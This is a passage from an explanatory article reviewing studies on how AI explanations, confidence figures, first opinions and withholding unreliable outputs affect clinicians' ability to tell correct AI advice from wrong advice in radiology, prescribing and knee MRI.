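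Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations damaged the students' ability to tell good advice from bad. They found that explanations increased how much students changed their minds, and did so more for wrong advice than for correct advice. But correct advice often matched what students already believed, which left them little room to change their minds, so this measure can show a loss even when students judge advice they disagree with about as well as before.

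Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty would protect students from wrong advice. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' accuracy by 3.1 points with the single answer and by 6.6 points with probabilities. The researchers suggest that a convincing argument makes an uncertain answer sound settled. Students who saw both probabilities and an explanation were still right more often when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single explained answer (11.6% against 7.3%), but less often when it was correct (91.7% against 95.6%). Probabilities seem to have made students more cautious about all the advice.

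### Why the experiments on explanations disagree

The altered recommendations in Milan may have been easier to catch than real errors. Pesapane and colleagues changed the category but kept the original model's heatmap. If the model had found nothing suspicious and the researchers raised its category by one step, the heatmap would not have matched the recommendation, and a radiologist could have used that mismatch to reject the advice. When an AI itself mistakes harmless tissue for cancer, its heatmap is likely to highlight that tissue and so match the recommendation.

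In Wuhan, GPT-4o wrote each explanation to support its own recommendation, so it argued as fluently for a wrong drug as for a right one. Khanna and colleagues assume in their theory that explanations are equally good on average whether the advice is right or wrong. How convincing such an explanation sounds cannot help anyone tell right advice from wrong. A student who knew enough to spot a false step in the argument could still use it, but these students got more than a third of such questions wrong on their own.

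The designs differ in other ways. The Milan study had only six readers, and they always saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the mammograms, so practice may explain part of the fall. The chest X-ray experiment compared two explanations with each other, while the other two experiments compared an explanation with no explanation.

Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger test of image-based explanations, described in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. They showed 572 clinicians nine cases of hospital patients, some with predictions from an AI that the researchers had made systematically biased. The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss, as the physician Suman Pal pointed out in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

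An explanation seems most likely to raise d′ when it points to evidence that the clinician can check and that looks different when the AI is wrong. A box drawn on an X-ray sometimes does this, but a well-written argument often doesn't, and then it mainly lowers the clinician's threshold for accepting advice.

### Giving an opinion first

Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists should read each image and record their impression before they see the AI's output. Their own results show that this may not protect them much. In half of the altered cases, the AI's recommendation appeared only after the radiologists' first reading, and it still led them to abandon a correct impression for the wrong one in 33.9% of readings, compared with 36.1% when the AI's advice came first.

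The difference is four readings out of 180, so the true benefit could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 12 points. The two figures also measure slightly different mistakes. But if committing to an opinion first had made these radiologists much harder to mislead, the results would probably have shown it. With heatmaps, the rate after a first reading fell to 17.2%, again almost the same as when the AI came first.

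A first opinion could still affect c by making people reluctant to change their answers. It raises d′ only if the unaided reading makes the clinician notice something she would have missed with the AI's answer in front of her. Pesapane's team also recommend training in the AI's typical failures and teaching based on past disagreements, which could help readers tell one case from another. The Milan experiment tested neither kind of teaching.

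### Withholding doubtful output

If software can identify which of its outputs are unreliable, it need not show them. Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital tried this on tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury. Forty clinicians read 200 MRI scans with and without an AI, two weeks apart and in random order. The AI displayed a confidence figure with each diagnosis, calculated from its accuracy on 2,273 earlier scans. The researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on the AI when this figure was low.

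The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the 8,000 readings with the AI, it corrected 833 mistakes the clinicians had made without it, but misled them in 132 readings they had got right without it. Those 132 were almost half of the 290 remaining errors.

If the unaided readings count as first opinions, the clinicians accepted about 97% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 24% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of about 2.6. The ear specialists and trainees in Yi and colleagues' study scored far lower, at 1.5 to 1.8. The 2.6 is probably too high, because a clinician who misreads a scan once may well read it correctly the next time without help, and this analysis would count that as accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice.

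When the AI was least reliable, with a stated confidence of 25%, it misled the clinicians more often than it corrected them, even though they had seen the confidence figure and a warning. All 20 clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

The researchers then fitted a model to find the range of outputs in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. That range contained 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated what would have happened if the software had given no advice on those scans by substituting each clinician's unaided answer.

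| | AI shown on every scan | AI withheld on 16 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in which the AI misled a clinician | 132 | 77 |
| Readings in which the AI corrected a clinician | 833 | 806 |
| All errors with the AI available | 290 | 265 |

Withholding advice on those 16 scans prevented 55 misleading suggestions and lost 27 corrections. This is a much better trade-off than a general warning can offer, because it removed only the advice most likely to be wrong. It doesn't improve clinicians' own judgement, which they still need for the advice on the other scans. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the range and tested it on the same readings.

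In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for predictions of death, intensive-care admission and readmission to hospital. A second model, the auditor, identified predictions likely to be unreliable so that the system could withhold them. When the AI was better than the clinicians, this improved their joint performance without making it less fair to particular groups of patients. When the clinicians were better, leaving them to decide alone was as fair or fairer. Adding an estimate of the AI's uncertainty helped the auditor choose which predictions to withhold. Both studies simulated the effect of withholding predictions, so it is not yet known how clinicians respond when an AI withholds one.

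Clinicians' response to a withheld answer may depend on the display. Someone reading a mammogram could easily mistake a withheld answer for an all-clear, so the screen would have to show that the software has no answer for this case. That message might also be useful as a sign that the case is difficult for the software.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In Berger and colleagues' simulation, people don't have to judge the advice themselves because an independent tie-breaker who hasn't seen it gives an opinion. An AI can do something similar by helping a person weigh the evidence without recommending an answer. Benk and Miller compared such a design with ordinary recommendations in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. In their study, 290 British adults looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme connected some of them. GPT-4 provided the help, which was right 70% of the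 time.

One group worked without AI, and a second saw a yes-or-no recommendation. A third saw the recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth had the tool but no recommendation. Here d′ measures how well people recognised a theme and c measures how readily they reported one, because two of the groups had no advice to accept or reject.

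| Help from the AI | Change in c, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tool for exploring alternatives only | −0.09 (not significant) |

The explanation shifted people furthest towards reporting a theme, and adding the exploration tool to a recommendation did not undo the shift. Knowledge of the task improved people's ability to discriminate (d′) but did not prevent the change in their response criterion (c).

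No design significantly changed d′ overall. All groups improved between the training and test trials, and the group with only the exploration tool improved most, but a session of 20 trials is too short to show whether that advantage would grow. That group also took the longest, 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. A radiologist in a screening programme would need a clearer gain in accuracy to justify the extra time on every case, although a hospital could reserve the slower design for images that the software can't classify reliably.
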